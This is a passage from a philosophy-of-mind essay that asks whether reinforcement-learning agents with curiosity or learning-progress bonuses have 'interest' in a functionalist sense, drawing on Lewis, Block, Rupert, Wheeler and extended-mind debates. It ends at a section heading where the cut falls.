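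Weighting the clauses breaks the tie. If fading counts three times as much as each other clause, the learning-progress agent gets 5 points out of 7 (71%), the surprise-bonus agent 57% and hunger 43%. If attention and memory each count three times as much instead, hunger gets 5 points out of 9 (56%) and both agents get 44%. Someone who thinks interest is mainly about learning might choose the first weighting, and a teacher who cares about what students take in and remember might choose the second. If scoring more than half is enough to count as interested, the learning-progress agent is interested under the first weighting but not under the second.

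Common sense doesn't provide the weights. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, points out that platitudes describe what is typical of a state, but not what to conclude about a state that is typical in some ways and not in others. Wadham quotes the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who draw a comparison with pens. A typical pen uses ink, fits in the hand and has a nib. A pen can lack any one of these features, but something that lacks too many isn't a pen, and "too many" is vague.

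The agent's shortcomings can together disqualify it even if none of them would alone. People with amnesia can be interested in things they will soon forget, so better memory isn't essential to interest. Some people give up easily on things that interest them, so persistence isn't essential either. Wadham shows why such replies are not enough by arguing in the same way that a drumstick is a pen. The drumstick can't write, but neither can a broken pen. It doesn't look like a pen, but some pens don't either. Each reply is correct, but the drumstick still isn't a pen, because it lacks all these features at once.

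The person with amnesia is a poor comparison for another reason. Lewis defines a mental state by what it typically does, so a state that helps most people remember things can still be interest in someone whose memory is damaged. An ordinary learning-progress agent isn't an exception like this, because its state doesn't improve memory in other agents of the same design either.

In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott objects to this reliance on what is typical because it makes an individual's mental state depend on what is statistically normal in a population. Suppose engineers redesigned most learning-progress agents so that the same state also controlled what they replayed. The state would then typically improve memory, and an unmodified older agent would come closer to being interested. Elliott still considers analytic functionalism one of the best approaches, and the problem may be fixable. But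 the problem is especially awkward for agents, since their designers can quickly change what is typical.

### Rivals for the name

Hunger satisfies three of the five clauses but isn't interest, because people have another state that fits the definition better. An agent with only one drive has no other candidate, so its learning-progress state could count as interest if it fits the definition closely enough.

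Sometimes two states in the same agent each fill part of the role of interest. Suppose an agent has a learning-progress bonus and a separate rule that replays experiences with large prediction errors. The state produced by the bonus drives approach and fades with mastery, while the state involved in replay strengthens memory. If both fitted the definition of interest equally well, the name "interest" would refer to nothing on the view Lewis held in 1972. Lewis later preferred to call such a name ambiguous.

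The five clauses also fit human curiosity about as well as they fit human interest. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) warns that requiring only most of the platitudes makes it harder to distinguish states that share most of them. Interest differs from curiosity partly because it can continue after a question has been answered, but none of the five clauses covers this. A learning-progress agent may therefore deserve to be called "curious" at least as much as "interested".

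### A list from reinforcement learning

The choice of roles matters as much as the weights. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) propose a different list for curiosity in agents built on language models, made up of five "commitments". An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone has given it, and one that meets all five has open-ended curiosity.

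| Commitment | What it requires | Learning-progress agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions | Yes, with its world model |
| Update from interaction | Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes | Yes, if it keeps training as it acts |
| Act to learn | It chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions | Largely, through its policy |
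| Retain the improvement | What it learns survives after the observations have left its immediate context | Yes, in its networks |
| Choose what to investigate | It decides for itself what is worth predicting | No, because its designers decide |

A learning-progress agent does better on this list than on the five roles. Amayuelas and colleagues made the list by looking for what earlier designs for curious agents in reinforcement learning had in common, and one of the co-authors, Schmidhuber, proposed the learning-progress bonus. Agents from this tradition therefore meet much of the list by construction. The list is useful for making engineers say what they mean by "curiosity", but meeting it is little evidence that an agent has what people have.

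The two lists overlap less than they seem to. "Act to learn" is a kind of approach, but "retain the improvement" is much weaker than the memory role, because an agent that remembered everything equally well would satisfy it. The coarse description leaves out attention and persistence. It also includes improvement, which human interest doesn't require, since people can watch a sunset with great interest without getting any better at predicting sunsets.

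Amayuelas and colleagues deny that current language-model agents are curious in this sense, though they think a few come close. Such a model's weights stay the same during use, so it applies the same function to whatever text it is given. Random sampling and searching through several lines of reasoning change which outputs it produces, but don't improve its predictions about the world. For example, an agent studying a new material might think of many hypotheses and test them in an arbitrary order. A curious agent would predict what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, run the most informative one, and use the result to choose the next.

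Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model could satisfy the first two commitments if its predictions improve as it reads about the results of its earlier actions. But they argue that the model doesn't choose its actions in order to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the text drops out of its context. They count a system called WorldLLM as an example of the first four commitments, even though its weights never change. It keeps a written list of hypotheses about its environment, revises them as it observes the results of its actions, and explores where they predict badly.

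Some bonus agents have difficulty meeting the same standards. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement-learning training doesn't make a language model curious, because its weights change between episodes and not in response to what it has just seen. By that reasoning, a learning-progress agent stops meeting the second commitment once its designers freeze its networks after training, even if it keeps visiting the same places. But because they accept prediction error as one measure of expected improvement, their list may be too lenient for an agent caught by the noisy-TV problem.

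### Systems without minds

A loose description of a mental state may fit things that have no mind. Block calls this mistake liberalism. One of Block's examples is a machine that sells Coke for a dime and has two internal states. In the first state, a dime gets a Coke and the state stays the same, while a nickel gets nothing and switches the machine to the second state. In the second state, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. A very crude functionalist might call the first state a desire for a dime and the second a desire for a nickel, though, as Block says, actual functionalists make such claims only about systems with far more complicated internal states.

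Pain is a better test because the description sounds psychological. Suppose our whole theory is that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and that worry wrinkles the brow. Block notes that if we replace the words "pain" and "worry" with variables, a simple machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recorded "ouch" could fit the theory without being in pain.

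We can build a similar counterexample to the sentence for interest. Imagine a wheeled security camera that estimates the average brightness of each corner of a warehouse. While its estimate for a corner is improving, the camera zooms in on that corner, rolls closer, stays there and saves the footage at a higher resolution. When the estimate stops improving, it moves on. A single state, the improving estimate, satisfies all five clauses, so the camera fits the definition better than the learning-progress agents in the training experiments. A short program could do all this, and hardly anyone would say the camera was interested in the corner.

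A defender of the coarse description could accept that the camera is interested in some minimal way, but then learning that an agent is interested tells us very little about it. The defender could instead say that the five clauses leave out much of what people know about interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to the general charge of liberalism in this way, noting that careful questioning can draw out more common-sense knowledge than people can list straight away. Lewis also came to think that gathering platitudes was not enough, because our knowledge of how minds work is largely tacit, like our knowledge of grammar. If we asked people why the camera isn't interested, many would probably say that it doesn't want to find anything out.

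Adding clauses to the description won't answer every version of the objection. Block also imagines a billion people with radios who each follow a simple rule, so that together they control an artificial body as a person's brain would. This system would fit even a very detailed description of the person's functional organisation, yet Block doubts that it would feel anything. If being interested has to feel like something, perhaps no list of causes and effects is enough. But bonus agents are so much simpler than a person that a richer description might exclude them before this question arises.

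### Beliefs and desires

Lewis already has the resources for a richer description, because he defines mental states together, as a package. A woman who is interested in volcanoes opens a book because she wants to learn about them and believes that the book will help. If someone has swapped the covers, she opens the wrong book. Interest therefore leads to approach partly through other mental states. The philosopher Spurrett describes a belief as what an agent represents as being the case and a desire as what it wants. The approach clause then becomes:

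∃x∃y∃z [x tends to produce y, and y together with z tends to cause approach]

where x is interest, y is a desire to find out more and z is a belief about how to do so. This alone won't exclude the camera, because the variables could stand for almost anything. Its brightness estimate could pass for z, and a signal to its motor for y. The definition also needs clauses about what beliefs and desires do. For example, beliefs change with evidence, follow from other beliefs, and combine with many different desires to produce different actions.

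Some bonus agents have something like beliefs, but don't use them in the right way. An agent's world model changes with what it observes, as beliefs do, but in many designs the model's predictions are used only to calculate the bonus, not to choose actions. Suppose we edited the world model so that it predicted only a blank wall behind a door that the agent often opens. A person who came to believe this would probably stop opening the door at once, but the agent would keep opening it until new rewards had changed its policy.

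Agents that plan come closer. Haber and colleagues built one that chose its actions by predicting where its world model would make mistakes, so changing those predictions would change its next action without further training. The predictions are much more like a belief that guides behaviour, though the agent can use them for only one purpose. A person can use the belief that there is a wall behind a door to give directions, hang a picture or win a bet.

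Whether bonus agents have desires is less clear. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because they learn from what their outputs achieve, and so learn to exploit each output's effects on later inputs. That is a reason to think of a bonus agent as pursuing something. But Butlin also says that part of the function of desires is to combine with beliefs to cause motivation, and a policy that ignores the world model doesn't combine anything with beliefs. Some philosophers require less, holding that to desire something is roughly to represent it as a reward. A bonus agent could meet that standard if its value estimates count as representing things as rewards.

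Even then, the desire might have the wrong object. The woman wants to know about volcanoes, and equal progress in tax law wouldn't satisfy her. A learning-progress agent has no preference between two subjects that offer the same progress for the same effort. On one view that de Font Reaulx discusses, reward consists in satisfying acquired goals, such as proving a particular theorem. This would tie reinforcement learning closely to ordinary explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. But acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning already requires something to aim at, so anyone who holds this view has to explain where the first goals come from. Simple bonus agents avoid this regress only because their designers supply the reward formula, which is not an acquired goal.

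We can't solve the problem by requiring very sophisticated beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty for pain. If the definition of pain mentions highly articulate beliefs, animals that lack such beliefs can't be in pain. Similarly, an eight-month-old who watches a box to see whether a toy will appear may have no articulate belief about what there is to learn from it. If the infant counts as interested, the definition of interest can require only modest beliefs and desires. An agent that plans how to improve its predictions might have these, though to count as interested it would also need to process interesting things more thoroughly and remember them better. An agent that follows a policy learned by trial and error, without consulting its world model, would not have the required beliefs and desires.

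## Finer descriptions of the role that exploration bonuses do not meet

Requirements beyond beliefs and desires exclude more agents, but an agent that fails one may lack only the kind of interest that people have, or it may lack interest of any kind. An octopus, for example, can be hungry even though it doesn't have human hunger, because its body and brain are so different from ours.

### The features of an emotion

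Psychologists often list interest among the emotions, so we can add detail by asking what emotions have in common. Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, imagine alien scientists who study life on Earth without any concept of conscious experience. The aliens could explain a reflex as a direct link between one kind of stimulus and one movement. But an animal may detect a predator by its smell, its shape or a snapping twig, and may then freeze, run or hide. To explain this, the aliens would have to suppose that any of these stimuli can put the animal in an internal state that can lead to any of these responses. Adolphs and Andler propose that we identify emotions in the same way, by their causes and effects, and leave feelings aside for now.

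They offer a provisional list of features, and expect any emotion to have most of them. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino summarises the list in a comment on Adolphs and Andler, and a learning-progress agent does poorly on it:

| Feature | In an interested person | In a learning-progress agent |
|---|---|---|
| Varies in intensity | Ranges from mild to absorbing | Yes, the bonus is a number |
| Is positive or negative | Mostly pleasant | Only relative to other rewards |
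| Requires an appraisal | Judges the thing new and understandable | Partly, by measuring its own improvement |
| Lasts from seconds to minutes | Still thinks about a puzzle after turning the page | No, the bonus lasts one step and the habits it builds last indefinitely |
| Has many causes and many effects | Volcanoes or chess can lead to looking, asking or reading | Partly |
| Engages the whole organism | Affects attention, movement and memory together | No |
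| Takes over, but allows some control | Distracts from work, though people can resist | No |
| Has expressions that can communicate | Others can see it | No |

The bonus isn't positive in the way that interest is pleasant, because only the differences between rewards affect which policy is best. Suppose designers add 10 to every reward in a task that never ends, and the agent values a reward one step later at 99% of a reward now. All of its value estimates rise by 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000, so the same policy remains the best, even if every reward used to be negative. By contrast, a person who finds a film slightly less dull than the alternatives may still not enjoy it.

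Many different things can earn a bonus, and the agent can respond to them in many ways. But in most designs, the policy doesn't receive the bonus as an input. Training links each observation to an action, and unless it happens to create a shared state somewhere in the network, nothing in the agent corresponds to the state the aliens had to suppose.

Adolphs and Andler also borrow Herbert Simon's idea that emotions interrupt whatever an animal is doing when it meets a new challenge, as when a grazing antelope sees a lion. Interest can interrupt people too, as when someone stops at a shop window on the way to a meeting. A typical bonus agent simply chooses its next action from what it observes, and β has already fixed how much the bonus counts relative to the task.

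Engineers could add several of the missing features. A lamp that glows with the size of the bonus would communicate it, and a design that fed the bonus into the policy, the visual processing and the replay rule would come closer to engaging the whole agent. Adolphs and Andler accept that robots could have emotions if they had the right structure of causes and effects, so their list excludes current bonus agents but not artificial agents in general. If interest has to be an emotion, which not everyone accepts, then an agent that doesn't fit the list lacks interest of any kind, because the list is meant to cover other animals too. An agent that did fit it still might not be interested, because fear also has these features.

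Scarantino objects that the features look like platitudes, which a scientific theory should be free to discard. Adolphs and Andler reply that the list is a starting point for science to revise. They also disagree about whether having emotions requires a particular kind of history. Adolphs and Andler deny that an exact duplicate of a person, created by chance a moment ago, would have emotions, because nothing in its past determines what its states are for. Scarantino replies that if we infer emotions from what creatures can currently do, we have to credit the duplicate with them too. Neither view of history rules out bonus agents, because Adolphs and Andler count engineering as a suitable history, and engineers built the bonus to make agents explore.

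### Judging that one can understand

Psychofunctionalism defines interest by what psychologists discover about it. Silvia's tests suggest that one of its causes is the judgement that one can understand something. Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025), in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, give a similar account of curiosity. They argue that noticing a gap in one's knowledge can't be enough to cause curiosity, because encyclopedias would then be addictive. People must also judge that the gap is novel, relevant to them and something they can cope with, which involves more than being able to understand it. In one of their examples, people may want to find out about a spouse's infidelity if they feel able to end or repair the marriage, but avoid finding out if they can't afford a divorce.

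Expected learning progress, as in the hiding game, is the most promising substitute for this appraisal in an agent. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) describes curiosity based on learning progress as relative to the agent's capability. A physics lecture might offer a lot of progress to a student who knows calculus and almost none to one who doesn't, and a judgement of understanding should differ between them in the same way. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) likewise proposes that people's monitoring of their own thinking guides their curiosity by predicting what they will learn.

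But expected progress can be zero for opposite reasons, as these invented figures show:

| Activity | Current error | Error expected next time | Expected progress | Likely human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle one has already solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | Boredom |
| A lecture in an unknown language | 8 | 8 | 0 | Confusion |
| A new puzzle of manageable difficulty | 8 | 5 | 3 | Interest |

The agent could use its current error to distinguish the solved puzzle from the lecture, but the learning-progress formula includes only the change in error. Expected progress is a reasonable stand-in for the judgement that one can understand something, but not for the whole of coping potential, because it doesn't measure whether one could cope with the answer.

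Agents with surprise or count bonuses do not fit this description, because neither bonus depends on whether the agent can learn anything. An agent that measures its progress only afterwards also has a problem, since the judgement about whether it can learn is supposed to help cause interest. Its value estimates may forecast progress, but they are reliable only in situations like those it has already met. Agents that calculate expected learning progress or expected information gain before acting fit the description better.

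This is mainly a reason to deny that the excluded agents have human interest. A creature drawn to everything unpredictable would have strange tastes, but that alone wouldn't show that it had no interests.

### A question to answer

A person can be interested in one question about a thing and indifferent to others. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, therefore describe interest as an attitude whose content is a question. Someone watching two animals fight may believe that the larger one will win, and this belief is either true or false. An interested spectator also has an attitude with the content "who will win", which holds their attention until they learn the answer or a stronger motive takes over. Curiosity works the same way, but may also require action, such as walking over for a closer look.

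On this account, the spectator doesn't need to think about their own ignorance. *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024) points out that if curiosity were a desire for knowledge, cats and rats would seem to need self-awareness to have it, and we lack evidence that they are self-aware. Anyone who excludes agents because they can't represent their own ignorance may have to exclude rats as well.

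Carruthers and Williams support their view with experiments on infants who saw apparently impossible events. Infants who had seen an object pass through a solid wall later banged the object on a surface, while those who had seen it hang in the air without support repeatedly dropped it. Both events were surprising, but the infants responded to each with the kind of test that would answer the question it raised. An agent trained on a surprise bonus would instead learn to repeat whatever had surprised it, for example by pushing the object at the wall again.

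Information gain comes closer. Suppose that an agent thinks a toy is equally likely to be solid or not, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Banging the toy makes a noise 90% of the time if it is solid and 10% of the time if it isn't. After banging it, the agent's remaining uncertainty is

−0.9·log₂ 0.9 − 0.1·log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

so the expected gain is 0.531 bits. If the toy would fall in the same way whether or not it was solid, dropping it offers nothing, and the agent will choose to bang it. However, suppose that a cup also hides a ball that is equally likely to be red or blue. Lifting the cup offers a full bit, so the agent will lift the cup first. The colour of the ball is no answer to someone who wants to know whether the toy is solid. Designers could give the agent a question by counting only information about the toy's solidity, which would make the cup worth 0.

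It may not matter why the agent wants the answer. In *The Examined Life*, Friedman (2026) uses "curiosity" for the state anyone is in when a question arises for them, even if they want the answer only for some further task. But the question has to arise for the agent, not just for its designers. Having a question might also give bonus agents some of the attention they lack. According to *Attention, consciousness, and the semantics of questions*, we bring an interest to perception in the form of a question we seek to answer.

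Ordinary bonus agents have no such question, but perhaps curiosity doesn't need one. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* proposes that a signal of ignorance directly creates urges to attend, approach and investigate. In this account, the animal predicts what these actions would be like, and the prediction makes them attractive. Learning then rewards the animal and weakens the signal.

The theory has two main arguments against the view that curiosity is directed at questions. The first is that curiosity can fade gradually, as when a young rat gets to know a maze, whereas a simple question is either answered or not. A more detailed question, such as which landmarks the rat needs to find its way, could be answered gradually, but it seems unlikely that a rat or a bee could represent anything so complicated. The second is that animals weigh curiosity against other motives, as when someone is curious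 about what a bear will do but also afraid of it. The prospect of watching the bear can seem attractive and so compete with the fear, but it is unclear how a question could seem good or bad in itself.

If the motoric theory is right, agents don't need a question to be curious. The theory's account of reward also sounds much like a learning-progress bonus. But in the theory, a signal of ignorance creates an urge before the animal has learned anything, while a bonus usually arrives after learning. By design, the theory doesn't cover interest, though it suggests that interest and curiosity have similar mechanisms. If people's interest always concerns a question, ordinary bonus agents lack human interest. They lack every kind of interest only if simpler animals also need a question to be interested.

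### Confusion, pleasure and boredom

Interest also has typical connections to other mental states. In the research that Erdemli and colleagues review, surprise can lead to curiosity or confusion, and then to enjoyment, frustration or boredom. Their own model predicts that a gap people find relevant but can't cope with causes anxiety, which makes them avoid the information. *Interest and Confusion* quotes Silvia, who describes confusion as a signal that people don't understand what is happening and need to do something different, such as try a new strategy, make more effort or withdraw. For example, a student who loses track of a proof may go back to the last line that made sense. But when a learning-progress agent stops improving, its bonus drops to zero and training gradually sends it elsewhere, whether it has mastered the task or learned none of it.

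These connections matter because a psychofunctional definition, like Lewis's, defines many states together. If the psychological theory behind it mentions confusion and boredom, a system without those states doesn't meet its definition of interest. Read strictly, then, the definition excludes all the bonus agents in the training experiments, whether or not they remember interesting things better. It would also exclude an animal that could be fascinated but never confused, so it is much more informative about human interest than about interest in general.

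The answer also depends on which psychological theory is right. Erdemli and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal by Murayama and colleagues to set aside curiosity and interest and explain learning by reward. On this view, a gap in knowledge is a cue, looking for the answer is an action, and interesting knowledge is the reward. People compare the reward with what they expected and adjust their future expectations. Bonus agents do something very similar. But if psychologists adopted this theory, the similarity wouldn't show that agents are interested, because the theory doesn't use interest to explain what people do.

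*A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* argues that people construe motivation from regularities in their experiences and behaviour, and that it isn't a single thing that causes a wide range of behaviour. If the same is true of interest, people may have no single state that directs attention, drives approach and strengthens memory. We then couldn't count an agent's lack of such a state as a way it differs from people.

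### How quickly interest acts

A chimpanzee that hears a threat between two rivals may look up at once because it can't predict who will win. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* treats this speed as evidence about the mechanism. If curiosity started only after the brain failed to settle on an answer, it would have to wait for a time limit to run out, yet it often starts almost immediately. A separate signal of ignorance that competes with the signals for each possible answer would avoid this delay. What people explore can also change from moment to moment. In *Curious Choices* (2025), infants explored freely, and what they had already explored drove what they sampled next.

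A bonus usually takes much longer to change behaviour. Suppose that an agent opens an unfamiliar door in 10% of the cases where it could, and that each opening earns a bonus of 1. A basic training method called policy gradient raises the log-odds of opening the door, ln[p/(1 − p)], by an average of

α × p(1 − p) × bonus

for each choice, where p is the probability of opening the door and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.01, the first choice raises p from 10% to only about 10.008%. If the bonus stays the same, p takes about 1,300 choices to reach 50%, by which time the agent has opened the door about 300 times. A learning-progress bonus would probably have faded long before then. A higher learning rate would help, but it can make training unstable.

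This comparison should count encounters rather than seconds, because a simulated agent may make thousands of choices in a second. People can become absorbed in something the first time they encounter it, whereas this agent needs hundreds of encounters. A fully trained agent may go straight to a new door, but it does so out of a habit that earlier bonuses built, before it has received any bonus for the new door. The bonus therefore works less like an episode of interest than like the slow process that builds individual interest.

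Agents that plan with their bonus, like the one Haber and colleagues built, are a partial exception. Suppose such an agent expects a bonus of 0.3 from the blocks it is pushing and 0.1 from a ball, and then sees the ball roll uphill. If it now expects 0.5 from the ball, it can turn to the ball on its next step without retraining its policy. But Haber and colleagues' agent sought errors rather than progress, so it fails the requirement about understanding.

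Planning makes the agent approach the ball faster, but doesn't make the agent process it more thoroughly or remember it better. The agent also has to forecast its progress with something it may never have seen behave this way, and learning to make such forecasts can take a lot of training.

Slowness alone can show at most that an agent lacks the human kind of interest, because a creature whose interest took an hour to build up could still be interested. But it is hard to call a state engagement of any kind if it has no effect during the encounter that causes it, as when an agent's bonus acts only through gradual changes to its policy.

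### What interest feels like

Even if engineers one day built a planning agent that met all these functional requirements, some people would deny that it was interested unless being interested felt like something to it. Erdemli and colleagues describe conscious feeling as one of several components of emotion. Scarantino thinks emotions typically involve conscious feelings but don't require them by definition. Adolphs and Andler take no position, and allow that some organisms may have emotions without being capable of conscious experience.

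The evidence that interest has a feeling comes largely from what people report. Carruthers and Williams describe people whose brains were electrically stimulated in parts of a network that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp called SEEKING. They most often reported intense interest, including a sense that something very interesting was happening or about to happen. Infants and other animals can't give such reports, and Adolphs and Andler point out that researchers don't agree on any other reliable measure of feelings, so we can't directly check whether an interested infant feels anything.

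A functional test can't settle whether an agent feels interest unless we also have a theory of consciousness. To conclude that the agent feels interest, we would need to know that it has a certain functional organisation and that anything with this organisation has the feeling. Experiments on the agent can show how it is organised, but we need the theory to know whether that organisation is enough. As Adolphs and Andler note, there is no agreement on how to approach such a theory. If consciousness depends on living tissue, for example, an artificial agent would not be conscious even if it were a perfect functional match. Failing the test wouldn't settle the question either, because the agent might still feel something unless the feeling depends on the organisation it lacks.

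People who think interest requires a feeling still need a functional description of it. Adolphs and Andler argue that feelings alone can't distinguish emotions from states such as pain and hunger, which also feel good or bad and motivate behaviour. If an agent felt something while exploring, we would still have to ask whether it was feeling interest or something more like hunger.

If an agent matched people in every functional respect but experienced nothing, those who hold that interest must be felt would say it lacked interest of any kind, while those who think the functional role is enough would say it was interested.

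## Disagreement over which level of detail decides

A security camera fits a coarse description of interest, and no bonus agent built so far fits a detailed one, so we need a way to choose a level of detail. Philosophers have faced the same choice in debating whether a notebook can be part of someone's memory.

In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga recalls the address from memory and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the note does for Otto what a stored belief does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. As Wadham explains, Clark requires that Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily find things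 in it and normally trusts what he reads there.

A learning-progress agent resembles Otto's notebook in one respect. It does part of what a familiar mental state does, but by different means.

### The dilemma about memory

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, poses a dilemma for Clark and Chalmers. A detailed description of human memory doesn't fit the notebook in their example, and a description loose enough to include the notebook explains too little to be useful to scientists.

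Human memory has peculiarities that a notebook lacks. People who have learned that John is married to Sally find it harder to learn that he has since married Mary than to learn the names of an unfamiliar couple. They also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better after making up a sentence to link them than after reading someone else's, which psychologists call the generation effect. Otto can write down John's new marriage as easily as any other, and he can look up a copied sentence as easily as one of his own. Someone could perhaps design a notebook that imitated these effects, but Rupert points out that this would be a choice, whereas a brain can't avoid them.

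If remembering something only means having some sort of access to the information, then someone who lives in a library remembers everything in its books. Rupert asks what behaviour this could explain. Given enough time, most people can answer a hard question, either by searching the shelves or by closing their eyes and thinking, and the loose definition doesn't distinguish between these two ways of doing it.

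Interest presents the same dilemma. People remember interesting answers better without trying to, but designers can choose whether to add a replay rule that gives an agent the same effect. A description of interest that includes this effect therefore excludes an ordinary learning-progress agent.

If interest is instead whatever makes a system seek things out for no further reward, then agents with surprise bonuses and agents with learning-progress bonuses are both interested, but we can't tell from that which of them would get stuck in front of a television showing static.

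The five roles are more detailed than this but less detailed than a psychological theory, which may not be enough to escape the dilemma. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, objects to a similar compromise for memory, which is to use categories such as declarative memory (memory for facts and events). Rupert argues that such a category explains what people do because it comes with a fairly detailed list of causes and effects, and that anyone proposing a less demanding version would have to show that it still explained anything. Similarly, we could drop the memory role so that the learning-progress agent qualified as interested, but we could then no longer infer anything about what the agent will remember from the fact that it is interested.

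### Whether the more detailed model should win

A simple model and a more detailed one can explain the same behaviour. Rupert argues that we should use the more detailed model to decide what exists if it accounts for more of the data and the simple one leaves open what is going on. For example, we can explain Otto's trip by saying that he wanted to see the museum and believed it was on 53rd Street. The explanation holds whether he had the belief all along or acquired it when he read the note. Rupert therefore turns to the detailed models that cognitive scientists use, nearly all of which distinguish a system's lasting machinery from things it uses temporarily. In most people, that machinery is inside the body.

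The experiment with a car in a valley meets Rupert's conditions. Noise almost stopped agents with a prediction-error bonus from exploring, but had much less effect on agents with a learning-progress bonus. The formulas for the bonuses explain this difference, whereas saying that all the agents were interested in their surroundings doesn't. The word "interested" also leaves open whether the agents were in a state of interest or had only acquired habits from past rewards. By Rupert's rule, we should say that the agents had bonuses and policies, without adding that they were interested.

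A model with more adjustable parts can fit old data better without being closer to the truth, so the rule should select the detailed model only if it also predicts new data better.

The rule could also imply that people have no such state as interest, if the best models of them turn out not to include a single state of that kind. Rupert accepts this kind of result for memory. Human memory systems all involve changes in the strength of associations, but such changes also occur in perception and after brain damage. Rupert also recalls a memory conference with hundreds of researchers where, as far as Rupert could tell, no one presented work on memory in general.

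Rupert allows for broad scientific kinds, as long as scientists can get from a model of one case to a model of another by adding a term or adjusting some values. We can apply this test to the models of Ten and colleagues, which give each person a weight for competence and a weight for progress. If we set the competence weight to zero and the progress weight high, the model describes an agent that chooses whatever offers the most progress. But no choice of weights will produce better memory or closer attention, because the model doesn't include memory or attention.

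People and learning-progress agents may therefore both belong to a kind that is broad but still narrower than interest, which we could call "being drawn to progress". Even this is doubtful for many agents, because Rupert also requires the parts of the two models to be related in similar ways, and in most agents progress affects choices only through training.

### Martians and chauvinism

The philosopher Mark Sprevak imagines a Martian whose pain fades at a different rate from ours, who learns at different speeds and whose memory and perception are connected differently. The Martian still seems to have a mind. Wheeler (2015), in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, uses this example against Rupert because it suggests that a creature can have mental states without sharing these human details.

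Wheeler (*In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, 2010) accuses Rupert of chauvinism for letting the details of human psychology decide what counts as cognitive. In a passage Wadham quotes, Clark similarly writes that denying that an alien has memory because of such details would "scale new heights of anthropocentrism and neurocentrism".

Wheeler imagines a person whose memory works well but doesn't show the generation effect. Psychologists would want to study this person, but they would hardly conclude that the person had no memory. For interest we have a real case, because Silvia, Henson and Templin found two groups of people whose interest in abstract art had different main causes. If a description of interest fitted only one group, we would reject the description rather than conclude that the other group was never interested in art.

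Rupert replies that we would call the Martian's state "memory" because the word would be useful, and that a useful word need not name a scientific kind. People talk about "Bell Labs research", for example, even though the inventions made there have little else in common. Rupert suggests that we wait until we find Martians and then see whether our models extend to them. Artificial agents are the nearest thing we have to Martians, and it helps that we can look inside them.

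A learning-progress agent is much less like us than Sprevak's Martian, though. A Martian might remember everything perfectly, so that interest cannot improve her memory, and take an hour to become interested in anything. If she then asks question after question about volcanoes, skips dinner to keep reading and complains that the next book is dull, she certainly seems interested. She lacks only one or two features of human interest, whereas the agent lacks most of them. Wadham's drumstick shows that features can matter together even if no single one is necessary. The Martian is a good reason to reject very fine descriptions of interest, but not to accept one coarse enough to include the agent.

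Sprevak uses the Martian to argue that functionalism counts too many things as part of the mind. Suppose your computer contains a program that calculates the dates of the Mayan calendar thousands of years ahead, and that you have never used it or heard of it. Sprevak thinks that if a Martian's head contained such a program, we should count it as part of the Martian's mind. Clark and Chalmers hold that it makes no difference whether something is inside the head, so they would have to count the program on your computer as part of your mind.

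Wheeler replies that the program wouldn't be part of the Martian's mind either, because it isn't connected to the rest of what the Martian thinks and does. Human heads also contain things that aren't parts of the mind, such as the cells that hold neurons in place and feed them. Wheeler's reply suggests asking how many of an agent's other processes its bonus affects. In most designs, the bonus affects little besides the training of the policy and the value estimates. But the reply is about whether something belongs to an existing mind, so it doesn't establish whether the agent has one.

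The philosopher Mark Rowlands worries that this debate must end in stalemate, because each side assumes the level of detail that suits it. Wheeler tries to avoid the stalemate by arguing that a broad notion of memory is useful to science, since it would lead psychologists to study the unusual person as a case of memory. A broad notion of curiosity has been useful in the same way, since researchers have used ideas from bonuses for artificial agents to study infants and students. But the predictions in those studies came from the formulas for the bonuses, so their success is better evidence for the formulas than for a broad kind that includes both people and agents.

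Wheeler also accepts that fine details sometimes matter. For example, the ability of artificial neural networks to cope with noisy input and minor damage may depend on how they are organised at a small scale. Details matter for bonuses too, since a bonus for learning progress differs from a bonus for errors by a single subtraction. Even someone who defines interest coarsely therefore has to look at the details to find out which agents fill the role.

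### Mental states of another kind

An agent could have a mental state that is neither interest nor any other state people have. Shea (2018), in *Functionalist Interrelations Amongst Human Psychological States Inter Se, ditto for Martians*, distinguishes what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a particular state, such as a belief. What makes a state a belief is partly how it interacts with desires, perceptions and intentions. A Martian with a very different mind could have states that interact in their own way, none of which are beliefs. Shea can therefore say that Martians have minds, while denying that the records in a human notebook are beliefs.

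The distinction answers much of the charge of chauvinism when applied to interest. Human interest is connected to boredom, confusion and the desire to know, while the closest state in a learning-progress agent is connected to prediction errors, value estimates and a policy. If the agent has a mind, this state might be a mental state in its own right, and denying that it is interest would be no more chauvinist than denying that a bat's echolocation is sight.

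However, Shea's distinction leaves open how similar the connections have to be. An octopus's hunger is probably connected to its other states differently from ours, but we still call it hunger. We also call infants interested, though they may have no idea that they could look something up later. Every definition of a particular state must allow some differences, so even after deciding what it takes to have a mind, we still have to choose how detailed the definition of interest should be.

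### Descriptions of unequal detail

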